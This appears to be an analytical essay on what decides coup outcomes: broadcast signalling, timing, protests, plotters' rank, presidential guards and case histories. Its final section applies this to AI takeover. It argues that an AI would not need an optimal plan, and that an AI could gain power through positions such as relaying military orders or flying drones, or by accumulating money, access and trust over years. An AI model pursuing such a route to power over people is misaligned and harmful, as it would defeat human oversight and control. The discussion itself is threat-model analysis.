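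The link with success appears only in coups that aimed to replace the whole regime. In coups that aimed only to change the leader, tighter censorship had no clear effect. Eschenauer-Engler's explanation is that coups against a leader usually come from inside the ruling group, whose members can sound one another out in private, while outsiders have to win support in public. That makes sense, and it suggests broadcasting matters most to plotters who lack good contacts.

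Some of these results are less solid than others. When Eschenauer-Engler replaced censorship with a measure of media bias against the opposition, the link with success disappeared for coups in general but remained for regime-change coups. With a measure of how often the media criticised the government, it disappeared for regime-change coups too. The statistical model also assumes that the time since a country's last coup affects whether officers try again but not whether they succeed. That assumption may be wrong if memories of past coups shape officers' expectations, as Singh believes. The data also end in 2010, so they offer little evidence about coups in countries where smartphones are common.

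Singh doubts that social media can replace a broadcast. In 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a video on Twitter at about five in the morning, calling on the army to rise. An officer who saw it couldn't know how many others had, and he had reason to think few had, because following Guaidó's account could attract the attention of military intelligence. Singh adds that even a viral post spreads too slowly for a coup, which may be over in hours. The video was also weak because it showed Guaidó with low-ranking soldiers behind him and no senior officer at his side.

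Singh was less certain in 2016, when he told On the Media that it was too early to tell and that social media would matter more the closer they came to reaching many people at once. Erdoğan's video call suggests that new and old media can work together. He sent his message from hiding by phone, but a television channel broadcast it to the whole country at once.

Orbach expects future plotters to recruit allies in the media while they are still planning, and to cast doubt on the other side's news instead of trying to silence it. He thinks this makes coups more like election campaigns than Singh allows. Plotters would also have to let more people into the secret before they act, and any of those people might talk.

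### Signalling as part of the plan

A convincing signal that the plotters have won can partly replace force. Gaddafi's junior officers spoke for an army they didn't command, while the Soviet plotters had the army's commanders on their side and couldn't convince even themselves that the troops would obey. Plotters still have to plan, because they must arrange most of what makes the signal convincing in advance. They have to capture a broadcasting station, keep the ruler from using the others, find a credible person to speak, and have troops ready for the first officer who challenges their claim.

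Some of this depends on things that planning can't easily create. The Strategy Bridge suggests that plotters may be able to reach a microphone, or make a persuasive case once they have it, only because the army already regards the regime as illegitimate. A good broadcast would then be partly a result of the regime's weakness, not a separate cause of its fall. A general also starts with credibility that a captain has to build, and he can give orders through the army's own channels without going on air.

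How convincingly plotters must signal that they have won also depends on how the government responds. In Libya, one radio speech by unknown officers was apparently enough. In Turkey, the plotters faced a president who was alive, free and able to reach a national television channel within hours. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Turkey Has Had Lots of Coups. Here's Why This One Failed* (2016), they misjudged how their country had changed.

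The plotters made obvious mistakes. Plotters of ordinary ability might have thought to put a named officer on screen and to shut down CNN Türk before Erdoğan could use it, and neither step required a near-optimal plan. It is much less clear whether the coup would then have succeeded, since Erdoğan might have found another channel and the opposition parties would have had the same reasons to condemn the coup.

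## How much depends on when plotters move?

Plotters make two decisions about timing. Over weeks or years, they look for a political moment when the government is weak or other officers are ready to abandon it. Then they choose an hour when they can surprise the ruler's defenders, who will be slow to react. Even complete surprise may not be enough if the government is strong and other officers remain loyal to it.

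### Surprise on the day

On 5 September 2021, officers of Guinea's special forces left in the middle of a training course run by American soldiers, drove four hours to the capital, fought their way into the presidential palace and captured President Alpha Condé. *The Myth of the Coup Contagion* (Singh 2022) identifies their leader as the unit's commander, Colonel Mamady Doumbouya. The course may have given armed men an innocent reason to be travelling, but commanding an elite unit probably helped Doumbouya more once the shooting began.

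In a coordination game, surprise gives plotters a few hours in which undecided officers hear only from them. The advantage ends when the ruler or his allies can answer, as Omar Torrijos's supporters did in Panama in 1969, even though he was abroad when the coup began.

Relying on surprise also limits how many people plotters can safely recruit in advance. If each person who knows the plan has a 2% chance of giving it away, a plot with 10 accomplices stays secret 82% of the time and one with 50 stays secret only 36% of the time. A small group is more likely to surprise the government, but on the day of the coup it must win over all the commanders it didn't dare to approach earlier. Powell and Thyne don't record whether the government saw an attempt coming, so their data can't show how much surprise improves the chance of success.

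### Why new regimes are exposed

Little (2017), in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, suggests why some years are better for plotters than others. In his model, each of many officers wants to join a coup only if others do. When a regime survives an attempt, every officer learns that the regime is fairly strong, and knows that the others have learned this too.

The cutoff model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose officers think a new regime's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that regimes up to 0.5 will fall. The first attempt has a 50% chance of success. If it fails, everyone knows the regime's strength is above 0.5, so a second attempt under the same conditions would fail too. Now suppose officers become angrier and the gain from a successful coup triples, which raises the cutoff to 0.75. An untested regime would fall 75% of the time, but one that had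 survived the first attempt would fall only 50% of the time.

After a failed coup attempt, officers may not try again. In the cutoff model, the reasoning that leads officers to join starts with those who think the regime would fall without any help. Nobody can believe that after a failed attempt, so each officer may stay out because he expects the others to. Little finds that officers may then stay out no matter how dissatisfied they become. But this is only one of the model's equilibria, and others include later attempts.

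The model also helps explain why one successful coup so often leads to another. A success replaces a regime that officers have tested with an untested one. The model fits Venezuela's 13 failures less well, because officers there kept trying. But those attempts were spread over several governments, and officers may have thought they had to test each new government.

Baker and colleagues report averages that fit Little's prediction. They measure regime age as years since the last regime change, using Polity5, a dataset on political institutions.

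| Average in country-years with | No coup | Failed coup | Successful coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime age | 16.9 years | 11.5 years | 5.7 years |
| Growth in income per person | 1.9% | 0.2% | −2.1% |

These are correlations, and poverty or a divided army could make regimes both short-lived and easy to overthrow even if officers learned nothing from past attempts. The figure of 5.7 years may also be too low. If the averages use regime age in the year of the coup, a successful coup could count as a change of regime and reset the age to zero.

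Baker and colleagues' statistical models avoid that problem by using the previous year's values. Older regimes still face fewer coup attempts in these models, but the effect is modest. Ten extra years would lower the yearly chance of an attempt from about 8% to about 7%, all else equal. Regime age has no clear effect on regime strength, so there is better evidence that young regimes face more coup attempts than that they are easier to overthrow.

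### Protests as a public signal

A crowd in the capital can help plotters the way a broadcast does, without their having to capture a station. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, model a leader who faces possible protests and a possible coup. Citizens decide whether to protest based partly on their own impressions of the leadership, so the turnout is a summary of those impressions that everyone in the elite can see.

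An officer who sees a large crowd learns that the leadership is probably weaker than he thought, and he knows that other officers have seen the crowd too. As with a broadcast, even a general with good private evidence that the president is secure has to consider how less informed colleagues will react. He therefore becomes more willing to join a coup than the crowd's size alone would justify as evidence of the president's weakness. Casper and Tyson call this overreaction, though it is sensible for someone who needs to end up on the same side as his colleagues.

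The overreaction can also work against plotters. In *Coordination and Social Learning*, Huang (2016) finds that players in a game who learn from what others did earlier sometimes follow one another into the wrong choice. A disappointing turnout at one demonstration could therefore protect a weak regime for some time.

To test their model, Casper and Tyson combined an archive of data on protests and other political events with the Center for Systemic Peace's list of coups. According to a summary by The Journalist's Resource, mass protests made coup attempts more likely, especially where the press was freer. The increase was almost four times bigger with a move from a partly free press to a fully free one, presumably compared with a move from an unfree press to a partly free one. In the model, a free press helps citizens form similar judgments of the leadership, so officers can learn more about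 the leadership from protest turnout.

This result warrants some caution because rulers choose how much press freedom to allow. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* presents a model in which free media can mobilize people against a ruler, but also to restore him after a palace coup. A ruler who fears his own generals might therefore want a freer press. If so, countries with free media are not a random selection, and some of the difference may come from dangers their rulers already faced.

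Singh would object to a larger part of the argument. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), he sees no reason to believe that military factions hesitate to attempt a coup when public opinion is against them. But Casper and Tyson's model doesn't require officers to care what the public wants, only to see the crowd and know that other officers have seen it.

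Dorsch and Maarek (2015) offer a different explanation in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, arguing that elites may stage a coup to head off a revolution. In that case the crowd frightens officers into acting, and its value as a signal to other officers is secondary. In *Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty*, Johnson and Thyne (2018) add that foreign governments are less likely to punish a coup that follows protests. Johnson and Thyne expected protests to matter most when they were nonviolent or near the capital, and Peace Science Digest reports that such protests did more often lead to coups. A crowd near the capital is easy for generals to see and is also the most likely to storm the palace, so the finding doesn't decide between the explanations.

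This evidence is mainly about coup attempts. When Baker and colleagues allowed for protests affecting regime strength as well as attempts, their estimate suggested that protests weaken regimes, but if protests had no such effect, chance would still produce an estimate at least that large about a fifth of the time.

### Recessions

Coup attempts are also more likely after bad economic years. Galetovic and Sanhueza (2000), in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, estimate that a recession raises the probability of an attempt in the following year by 47%, a relative increase that would turn a yearly risk of 8% into nearly 12%. The general level of income had only a weak effect. They argue that recessions matter because people can't observe an autocrat's policies directly, so they judge him by the economy.

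The effect may be smaller than that. Baker and colleagues estimate that a fall in growth from 2% to −3% would raise the chance of an attempt from about 8% to about 9%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Galetovic and Sanhueza model coups in autocracies while Baker and colleagues include democracies.

The evidence that a recession helps a coup succeed is weaker. Income per person shrank by 2.1% on average in years with successful coups and grew slightly in years with failed ones, but a successful coup can itself disrupt the economy. When Baker and colleagues use the previous year's growth instead, they find no clear effect on regime strength.

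Regime age, protests and recessions all help predict when officers will attempt a coup, but none clearly predicts whether they will succeed. Timing may still matter, because if plotters wait for the launch threshold, good moments will mostly bring more attempts rather than a higher success rate. Hard times could also lead to more attempts simply by giving officers more reason to want power.

### Do coups spread from country to country?

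If coups were contagious, plotters would do well to move soon after a coup in a neighbouring country. Six coups succeeded between February 2021 and February 2022, five of them in Africa, compared with an average of two a year from 2015 to 2020. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke of an epidemic of coups.

Singh thinks the attempts in those twelve months coincided by chance, in countries already prone to coups. The eight countries involved were among those with the most attempts since 1950, so their officers had plenty of examples at home. West African plotters also told him that they knew about coups elsewhere but didn't consider them relevant to their own plans.

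Coincidence is a possible explanation, though not an obvious one. If successful coups happened at random and averaged two a year, about one year in 60 would have six or more. But people started talking about an epidemic only because the cluster had appeared, and several decades contain many twelve-month periods in which one could appear.

The most extensive test supports Singh. Miller, Joseph and Ohl (2018), in *Are coups really contagious?*, point out that earlier studies couldn't separate contagion from clustering or from shocks that hit several countries at once. They ran nearly 1.2 million models, combining different control variables with different lengths of time for a coup to spread. They conclude from the results as a whole that the evidence undercuts coup contagion, but they confirm that events with mass participation, such as protests, do spread. Coups could still spread indirectly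 if protests that cross a border give officers on the other side a signal to coordinate on.

Jonathan Powell and Salah Ben Hammou reply in *Are coups really contagious?* (Good Authority, 2021) that such tests usually look no more than three years ahead. Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952, and the coups they probably inspired came six years later in Iraq, ten in Yemen and 17 in Libya. The criticism is fair, but a longer window also makes it easier to find an earlier coup that might have inspired almost any later one.

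Powell and Ben Hammou doubt that the plotters of 2021 were learning tactics from one another. They suggest plotters may instead have learned that foreign governments would do little to punish them. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, who seized power in Sudan that October, could have noted how little General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi had suffered for his 2013 coup in Egypt. Singh also thinks that international norms against coups have weakened. If plotters expect lighter penalties after taking power, success becomes more rewarding in many countries at once, so coups could cluster even if no plotter copied another.

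### What good timing demands

In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh recalls officers who convincingly described their coup as a response to an elected leader becoming less democratic. He later found out that they had started plotting years earlier. The crisis didn't give them the idea, though it may have determined when they acted or given them a better excuse.

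Plotters can improve their odds by waiting for a crisis, even if they risk exposure in the meantime. Suppose they would have a 30% chance of success in an ordinary week and a 60% chance in a crisis. Each week there is a 2% chance that a crisis begins and a 1% chance that somebody exposes the plot. A crisis will come first about two thirds of the time, so waiting for one gives an overall chance of about 40%, compared with 30% for acting now. The plotters need only follow the rule of moving when a crisis starts.

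Being more selective could lower the plotters' chances. Suppose half the crises offer a 65% chance of success and half a 55% chance. If the plotters wait for the better kind, they have only an even chance of seeing one before exposure, and their overall chance of success falls to about 33%, so the crude rule is the best one in this example.

The result depends heavily on how well the plotters keep their secret. If the weekly risk of exposure were 4%, a crisis would come before the plot was exposed only a third of the time. Waiting for one would reduce the plotters' overall chance of success to 20%, so they would do better to act at once.

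Better information would help plotters much more than being selective. If one officer knew a year ahead when the crisis would come, he could wait until four weeks before it to recruit anyone. With a 1% weekly risk of exposure, his chance of success would be about 58% instead of 40%. Nobody can reliably predict a mass protest that far ahead, and more calculation may not help if only other people know the necessary facts. Some moments of weakness do have public dates, though acting on one doesn't guarantee success. Officers in Niger made a failed attempt in March 2021, days before a new president was due to take office, and the plotters in Gabon moved on the night of an election result.

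Choosing when to move is part of the plan. Plotters who wait three years for the right week and then storm the palace clumsily have planned the timing well but the assault badly. Their success would show that good timing can make up for poor tactics, but not that they could have succeeded without planning. Officers who learn that the ruler is about to arrest them cannot wait for a good moment, so whether the timing favours them is largely luck.

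Rulers watch for the same moments. After Egypt's coup in 1952, Middle Eastern monarchies took measures to protect themselves, and Good Authority cites data showing that governments make more coup-related arrests after recent attempts in neighbouring countries. A neighbour's coup may therefore both encourage plotters and make their task harder, which could be one reason researchers find so little contagion. A ruler can also double the guard on election night, but if he can't keep it doubled all year, plotters may do better on a less promising date that he doesn't expect.

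## Do better prepared and better placed plotters win more often?

If coups are like battles, as Luttwak holds, the more competent side should usually win. To test this, we have to separate competence from plotters' other advantages. If Luttwak is right, then among plotters who hold the same position and act at the same moment, those with better plans should win much more often.

Nobody has tested this directly, because no dataset measures the quality of the plotters' plans. Researchers have looked at whether plotters captured the leader, which usually takes some preparation, and at how senior the plotters were. Capturing the leader and seniority are both strongly associated with success. But senior officers have advantages besides better plans, and plotters may capture a leader because they are already winning.

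### Capturing the leader

Luttwak considers the leader the plotters' most important objective. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) tested across countries whether plotters who capture the leader win more often, using Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. Matthews searched news reports, biographies and histories to find out what happened to each leader.

A leader counts as captured if the plotters held him at any point, even if he later escaped or they killed him in custody. A leader whom rebel troops surrounded but never detained does not count. The final sample has 387 attempts, of which 193 succeeded. Powell and Thyne list 88 more attempts for the same years, and Matthews removed too few self-coups to explain the gap. The success rate is almost the same in both datasets, though, so the missing cases probably aren't mostly failures or mostly successes.

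With the other factors in the model at their medians, plotters who captured the leader had about an 84% chance of success, and those who didn't had about 25%. If these rates applied to the whole sample, plotters would have captured the leader in roughly 42% of attempts, and about three in ten successful coups would have happened without a capture. So capturing the leader is neither necessary nor sufficient, since the Soviet plotters of 1991 confined Gorbachev and still lost.

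Capturing the ruler probably helps. A ruler in custody can't rally his supporters or call in troops from outside the capital, and undecided officers who learn that he couldn't protect himself may conclude that the coup has already succeeded. But the gap between 84% and 25% doesn't show how much capture helps.

Suppose capturing the leader has no effect on whether a coup succeeds. Suppose also that half of all coups have strong backing in the army and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half have weak backing and succeed 10% of the time. Plotters with strong backing capture the leader in 80% of attempts, because few of his soldiers will fight for him, and plotters with weak backing capture him in 10%. Coups that captured the leader would then succeed 81% of the time, and the others 25% of the time. These figures are very close to Matthews's, even though capturing the leader makes no difference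 in this example.

Matthews controls for whether a general led the coup, for the army's size and funding, and for national income, democracy and recent revolutions. None of these measures how many officers were ready to desert the leader on the day of the coup. Matthews also records only whether plotters captured the leader, not when, so the data don't show whether a capture started the army's collapse or followed it.

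Presidential guards provide somewhat better evidence because they exist before a coup begins, so its progress can't have created them. Matthews estimates that plotters have a 56% chance of capturing a leader who has no guard outside the army's command, and a 28% chance if he has one. When a general leads the coup, the figures are 69% and 39%.

If a guard affected the outcome only by preventing capture, and capture had the full effect that the first result suggests, a guard would lower the plotters' chance of success from about 58% to about 42%. That would be a large effect for one unit, but it is much smaller than the difference between 84% and 25%.

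Plotters also choose which leaders to attack. If they move against a well-guarded leader only when they have some other advantage, guards protect leaders better than these figures suggest. But a leader who can build an effective guard may also be more secure for other reasons, in which case the figures would overstate how much guards help. Matthews ran another model that allows for plotters' choice of whether to attempt a coup, and reports that the key results held in nearly all such checks.

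The estimates for guards leave out coup attempts that the guard helped to plan. This is sensible for measuring how well guards protect a leader they haven't betrayed. But a ruler who creates a guard can't know that it will stay loyal, so he shouldn't expect it to halve his risk of capture.

### Success by rank

Albrecht and colleagues provide the clearest figures on the plotters' standing. They separate "elite officers", who belong to the political leadership as ministers, service chiefs or junta members, from "combat officers", who are political outsiders. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts and combat officers in 29%. Given the dataset's totals, that is about 146 of 191 attempts for elite officers and 83 of 286 for combat officers. The gap is 47 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 39 to 55, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

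A plotter's political standing can differ from his military rank. Gamal Abdel Nasser was a colonel both when he led Egypt's 1952 coup and when he sidelined General Naguib in 1954. Albrecht and colleagues count him as an outsider in 1952 but an insider in 1954, because by then he sat in the military junta. When they compared their data with De Bruin's, they found 49 outsider coups with a general among the plotters and 40 insider coups without one.

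Studies that use rank itself have similar results. Singh and Matthews both find that generals are more likely to take power, and Matthews also finds that they are more likely to capture the leader. Lower-ranking plotters are also common in these datasets. Singh counts 197 of 471 attempts as coming from the middle or bottom of the army, and De Bruin attributes 189 of 409 to colonels and lower ranks.

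The gap in success rates between insiders and outsiders can also account for most of the modest differences between regions. The table below applies each group's worldwide success rate to the number of attempts it made in each region.

| Region | Attempts | By political outsiders | Expected successes | Actual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 181 | 119 | 82 | 83 |
| Americas | 142 | 82 | 70 | 71 |
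| Middle East and North Africa | 77 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| Asia | 62 | 28 | 34 | 35 |
| Europe | 15 | 9 | 7 | 4 |

The match is partly luck, because chance would typically move the sub-Saharan total by about six coups even if the rates were exactly right. Still, insiders made more than half of the attempts in Asia, which is enough to explain its higher success rate.

Missing cases could distort the gap between insiders' and outsiders' success rates in either direction. A defence minister whose plot fails early may only lose his job, and historians may record a purge instead of a failed coup. Leaving out such failures would make insiders look more successful than they are. Albrecht and colleagues also dropped some events because they couldn't identify the plotters. Many of these may have been failed risings by obscure soldiers, in which case including them would lower the outsiders' success rate.

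### Better plans or better positions?

Senior officers might win more often because they plan better. They have run large operations, have capable staff and may know how the government intends to defend itself. Or they might win because their position makes planning easier or less necessary. A general can send thousands of soldiers into the capital through the normal chain of command, sometimes without telling them why. A captain would have to persuade the same soldiers to join, and any of them could report him.

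Both explanations fit the success rates. In the first half of this invented example, insiders and outsiders are equally likely to plan carefully, but their positions give them different chances of success. In the second half, position has no effect, and insiders plan carefully much more often.

| Explanation | Plotters | Chance with a careless plan | Chance with a careful plan | Share who plan carefully | Overall success |
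|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Insiders | 70% | 80% | 50% | 75% |
| Position | Outsiders | 10% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Planning alone | Insiders | 10% | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Planning alone | Outsiders | 10% | 80% | 27% | 29% |

Careful planning raises an insider's chance of success by only 10 percentage points under the first explanation, but by 70 under the second. It raises an outsider's chance a lot under both. So a careless plan could be enough for a defence minister even if captains need an excellent one.

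Matthews uses leadership by a general as a stand-in for the quality of the plan, reasoning that generals have better resources and people and so should have better-organised coups. This is contestable because those resources are also part of the plotters' position. Troops who obey a general make almost any plan more likely to work, including a bad one. Sutton raised the same objection to Singh's account of rank.

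The choice also affects how we read the result on capture. If rank mainly measures position, Matthews hasn't controlled for planning, and good plans may explain why some plotters both captured the leader and won. That explanation would fit Luttwak's view, because capture would then be partly a sign of a well-prepared coup, even if holding the leader contributes less to success than the 84% figure suggests.

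The success rates count against a purely tactical version of Luttwak's thesis. Majors and lieutenant colonels often have combat experience and direct control of fighting units, whereas many generals have spent years in offices. If skill in handling troops decided coups, these middle-ranking officers should succeed at least as often as their superiors, but they succeed less often. The rates don't rule out a broader version of the thesis, because planning a coup also takes political judgement, which a minister or service chief may have had more chance to develop.

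Insiders may also be more selective. An officer who already has power and wealth gains less from a coup than a captain would and has more to lose, so promoting a captain to general may make him more cautious as well as more powerful. If each group launched coups at exactly the lowest odds it would accept, a 76% success rate would mean that insiders feared failure about three times as much as they valued success. A 29% rate would mean that outsiders valued success about two and a half times as much as they feared failure. Preferences probably don't differ that neatly, but some of the gap could come from insiders turning down chances that outsiders would take.

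Comparing plotters with similar positions would be a better test of planning. Researchers could, for example, have raters score the plans of colonels who commanded similar units near the capital, without telling the raters who won. The scores would have to rely on what the plotters prepared beforehand, since historians tend to find more faults in plans that failed.

### Forces built to resist a coup

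Counterweight forces include presidential guards, militias, secret police and militarised police. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined new data on these forces with sixteen case studies and found that they make coup attempts less likely to succeed. They do so mainly by giving some soldiers a reason to resist, and less by making it hard for different forces to coordinate.

According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, members of these forces have reason to resist a coup because they expect to lose their status under a new government. Plotters would see them as a threat and might disband them. The plotters can promise not to, but they would have little reason to keep that promise once in power.

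This changes the coordination game because people who expect to lose from a successful coup won't join it just because they think it will win. Suppose the coup needs 60% of the country's usable force. If everyone might join, plotters need 60% of the officers, weighted by the strength they command. If a counterweight force with 20% of the strength will never join, they need 75% of the rest, and if it has 40%, they need everyone else. If an officer gains as much from joining a successful coup as he loses from joining a failed one, a 20% counterweight lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4, so some regimes that would otherwise have fallen would survive.

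Matthews found no clear link between the number of counterweight forces and a coup's outcome after controlling for whether the plotters captured the leader. This need not contradict De Bruin. If counterweight forces work partly by preventing that capture, controlling for it removes that part of their effect.

De Bruin finds that counterweights don't deter coup attempts, and that an attempt is more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new one. Officers may resent losing money and status to a rival force, or want to act before it is ready. But rulers may also create counterweights because they already fear a coup, and The Strategy Bridge notes that De Bruin can't rule this out.

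The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant link with attempts. De Bruin's case studies only partly fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and avoided a successful backlash, while Mali created a militia and its president fell. Ghana does not fit, because its president, Kwame Nkrumah, fell after creating a presidential guard.

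A reviewer for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, also doubts that counterweights are a good way to prevent coups, and wanted to see how the results on success change when counterweights are measured differently. That is a reasonable request, since Powell found that dividing the armed forces does deter attempts.

This disagreement affects how much success rates can tell us. If Powell is right, officers attempt fewer coups when a government becomes harder to overthrow, so success rates understate the added difficulty. If De Bruin is right, officers attempt coups about as often but fail more, so success rates are better evidence of what helps or hinders plotters. Fewer officers would then fit Capozza's description of waiting for acceptable odds.

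De Bruin finds that armed counterweights also raise the risk that a coup will escalate to civil war. One of the cases is the Dominican coup of April 1965, in which about 1,000 soldiers arrested the country's leader, Donald Reid Cabral. According to Matthews, most of the army stood by, while the police who were meant to balance it either joined the rebels or shed their uniforms and disappeared. The plotters met little opposition when they captured Reid Cabral, but the country still ended up in a civil war.

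### Would a better plan have changed the result?

Case histories give some idea of what plotters prepared and where their preparations failed, but they can't prove what would have happened under another plan. The cases here are also too few and too varied to give a success rate.

**Germany, July 1944.** The conspirators had one of the most elaborate plans of any coup. They had adapted Valkyrie, the home army's official plan for suppressing unrest, so that home army units would occupy Berlin on orders that looked legitimate. In the early afternoon, while nobody was sure whether Hitler was alive, their claim to have the whole army behind them influenced many officers.

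The plan was elaborate, and improving the part for Berlin probably wouldn't have changed the result, though a better plan for killing Hitler might well have. If the conspirators had a 50% chance of killing him and no chance of winning otherwise, even a perfect plan for Berlin could not have raised their overall chance above 50%. Hitler's death would not have guaranteed success either, because the conspirators may not have had the support they needed. A historian whom Orbach quotes calls the coup an election among the generals, almost all of whom chose Hitler.

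In South Vietnam in November 1960, Colonel Nguyen Chanh Thi and Lieutenant Colonel Pham Van Lieu led a force from several branches of the military against President Ngo Dinh Diem. Matthews describes much of their work as textbook. They took the broadcasting stations, the army headquarters and the airport. But the presidential guard had received warning and kept them out of the palace until two loyal divisions reached Saigon. The rebels then surrendered.

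This case is the strongest evidence here that planning matters, because the plotters achieved most of what they set out to do and lost to a guard and two divisions they knew about. A plan that dealt with either might have succeeded. But it's not clear that two middle-ranking officers could have carried out such a plan, since commanders they didn't control had to decide whether to rescue Diem. A group of generals overthrew him in 1963. Their seniority may explain why they succeeded, although his government had also lost much of its support by then.

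**Bangladesh, August 1975.** Despite their junior rank, officers with two battalions overthrew President Sheikh Mujibur Rahman within hours. Mujib had built up a militia of 30,000 to balance the army but had no presidential guard. The attackers killed him at his house, where they met no organised resistance, while other rebel troops kept the militia from leaving its stations.

The Bangladeshi plotters' plan was good enough to succeed, and their success was not entirely luck, because they had to keep a much larger force out of the fight. But Mujib had almost no protection at home. Matthews compares this case with South Vietnam to show what a guard can do, and the comparison is persuasive on that point. The same plan might have failed against Diem's guard. We can't tell how much worse the plan could have been and still have worked against Mujib.

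In Mali in August 2020, soldiers captured President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta, who was unprotected, and made him read a resignation on national television. The National Guard, whose duties included protecting political buildings, guarded foreign embassies but otherwise did not intervene. Matthews presents this as an example of how capturing a leader discourages resistance. It is equally good evidence that few soldiers were willing to defend him even before his capture. If so, a cruder plan would probably have succeeded too, and better planning would have added little.

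Niger's presidential guard was on the winning side three times between 2021 and 2026. ADF, a magazine about African armed forces, reports that the guard stopped an attempt by other soldiers in March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president. In July 2023 the guard, still commanded by General Tchiani, overthrew Bazoum, and in August 2026 it helped Tchiani's junta survive.

Tchiani needed little planning in 2023. He had commanded the guard since 2011, and Bazoum's home was inside its base. One researcher told France 24 that the guards were the only forces in direct contact with the president, which made it very easy for them to take control. Tchiani also had a strong reason to act, because Bazoum had cut the guard from 2,000 to about 700 and, according to several reports, was about to force Tchiani to retire.

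After the guard took the president prisoner, the rest of the army could still have opposed it. An adviser to Bazoum told *The New York Times* that General Salifou Mody, whom Bazoum had dismissed as military chief of staff that April, played a key role in winning the army's support. The junta then made Mody its vice-president. Winning over the army did take political skill, or at least a good choice of ally, but a captain with the same idea would have had much less to offer a former chief of staff.

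It is harder to say whether a better plan would have saved the rising of August 2026. The rebels had enough soldiers but lacked senior commanders. A plan that kept the junta's Russian allies out might have given them a real chance, but they were young soldiers from provincial units and had little to bargain with.

The military's successful coup in Madagascar in October 2025 is weak evidence of a good plan, because the government was already in trouble after weeks of street protests. The officers may have planned well, but they may only have needed to be the one armed group ready to act when the president lost support.

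## Would an AI, or people using one, need a near-optimal plan to take power?

If coups are any guide, an AI would not need a near-optimal plan to take power, since some officers have almost certainly done so without one. But coups also suggest that a good plan does little to help anyone who has no troops, no access to the leader and no standing with the people who must choose sides. How much this limits an AI depends on what people have already put it in charge of.

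### The argument from hard planning problems

Computer scientists call a problem hard when they have strong theoretical reasons to doubt that any program could solve all its large cases efficiently. A standard example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Calculating the length of one route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds the shortest one.

Planning can be hard in the same way. Suppose a plan has 20 actions and its success depends on their order. There are about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need 77 years to try them all. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only 22 actions in the same time.

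*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lists many results of this kind. For example, planning with incomplete knowledge of the situation is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as the route problem. According to *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025), a planner that can foresee the result of one move can find the best plan efficiently. With two or more moves of foresight, finding the best plan is NP-hard, and so also at least as hard as the route problem.

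Gwern sets out a general argument from such results in eight steps, in order to attack it. Applied to seizing power, it comes down to five:

1. Taking power means solving large planning problems of this kind.
2. No planner, however intelligent, can find the best solution to them in a reasonable time.
3. A more intelligent planner can therefore handle only slightly larger problems than a less intelligent one.
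4. Slightly better planning brings only slightly more power.
5. So greater intelligence would not give an AI decisive power over people.

Adams relies mainly on the second step. He thinks hard problems are common enough in ordinary life to limit an AI as they limit people. He also wants engineers to use them to create more obstacles, as cryptographers do by making it a hard problem to read a message without the key. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) makes the stronger claim that for some problems, even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find a good approximate answer.

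### The reply from coups

People face the same limits. According to *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the problems that theorists call intractable generally seem at least as hard for humans as for computers. The plotters behind the 245 successful coups on Powell and Thyne's list took power without being able to compute an optimal plan. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whom Gwern quotes, similarly argues that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem to defeat humanity, only to have better rules of thumb than ours.

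A near-optimal plan can also be far easier to find than the best one. Gwern cites a route through 1.9 million cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest length. Some problems can't be approximated this easily, and nobody yet knows whether the look-ahead problem has efficient approximations. But the difficulty of finding the best plan protects governments only if adequate plans are hard to find too.

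Even an adequate plan is sometimes hard to find. In STRIPS, a standard way of describing planning problems, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, so accepting a worse plan doesn't always make the search easier. The difficulty depends largely on how common adequate plans are. If one order in a million were good enough in the 20-action example, a program that tried orders at random would find one almost at once. Coups are evidence that adequate plans have been common enough for at least some plotters to find without a computer.

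A program can only search like this if it can tell which plans would work, and it can't calculate what a colonel will do if he hasn't made up his mind. An AI might therefore have to test parts of its plan in the real world, which takes time and gives people a chance to notice. This seems a better argument for human safety than the one from hardness, because it doesn't assume that the AI needs a perfect plan.

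*10 quick takes about AGI* quotes a broader claim, that one incomputable step makes a whole plan incomputable, and objects that such claims don't explain why this would limit what an AI can do. Coups support the objection, because plotters have never been able to compute whether the army will accept a coup, and they act on a guess.

The evidence from coups doesn't show that extra intelligence brings much extra power. If an ordinary plan is enough for a well-placed general, a brilliant plan may add little. Gwern argues that small advantages matter a great deal in competition. He estimates that the chess program Komodo would score 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win 99.8% of five-game matches. But plotters usually get only one attempt and, unlike chess players, rarely start with forces equal to their opponent's.

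### When a good plan is not enough

Even if an AI could always find the best plan available, its chance of success would still depend on its position. Political insiders have succeeded at coups far more often than outsiders, perhaps mainly because of what they control. An AI with no soldiers and no office would be in a weaker position than an army captain, so intelligence alone might not be enough for it to take power.

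But people may already have given an AI a position. Software that passes on an army's orders or flies its drones has something like the access of a presidential guard. An AI could also plan to acquire a position by spending years gaining money, access and trust. Coup datasets don't capture this preparation because they record what plotters held when they moved. If those years count as part of the plan, planning matters more than the coup record suggests, but people also have more time to discover the plan.

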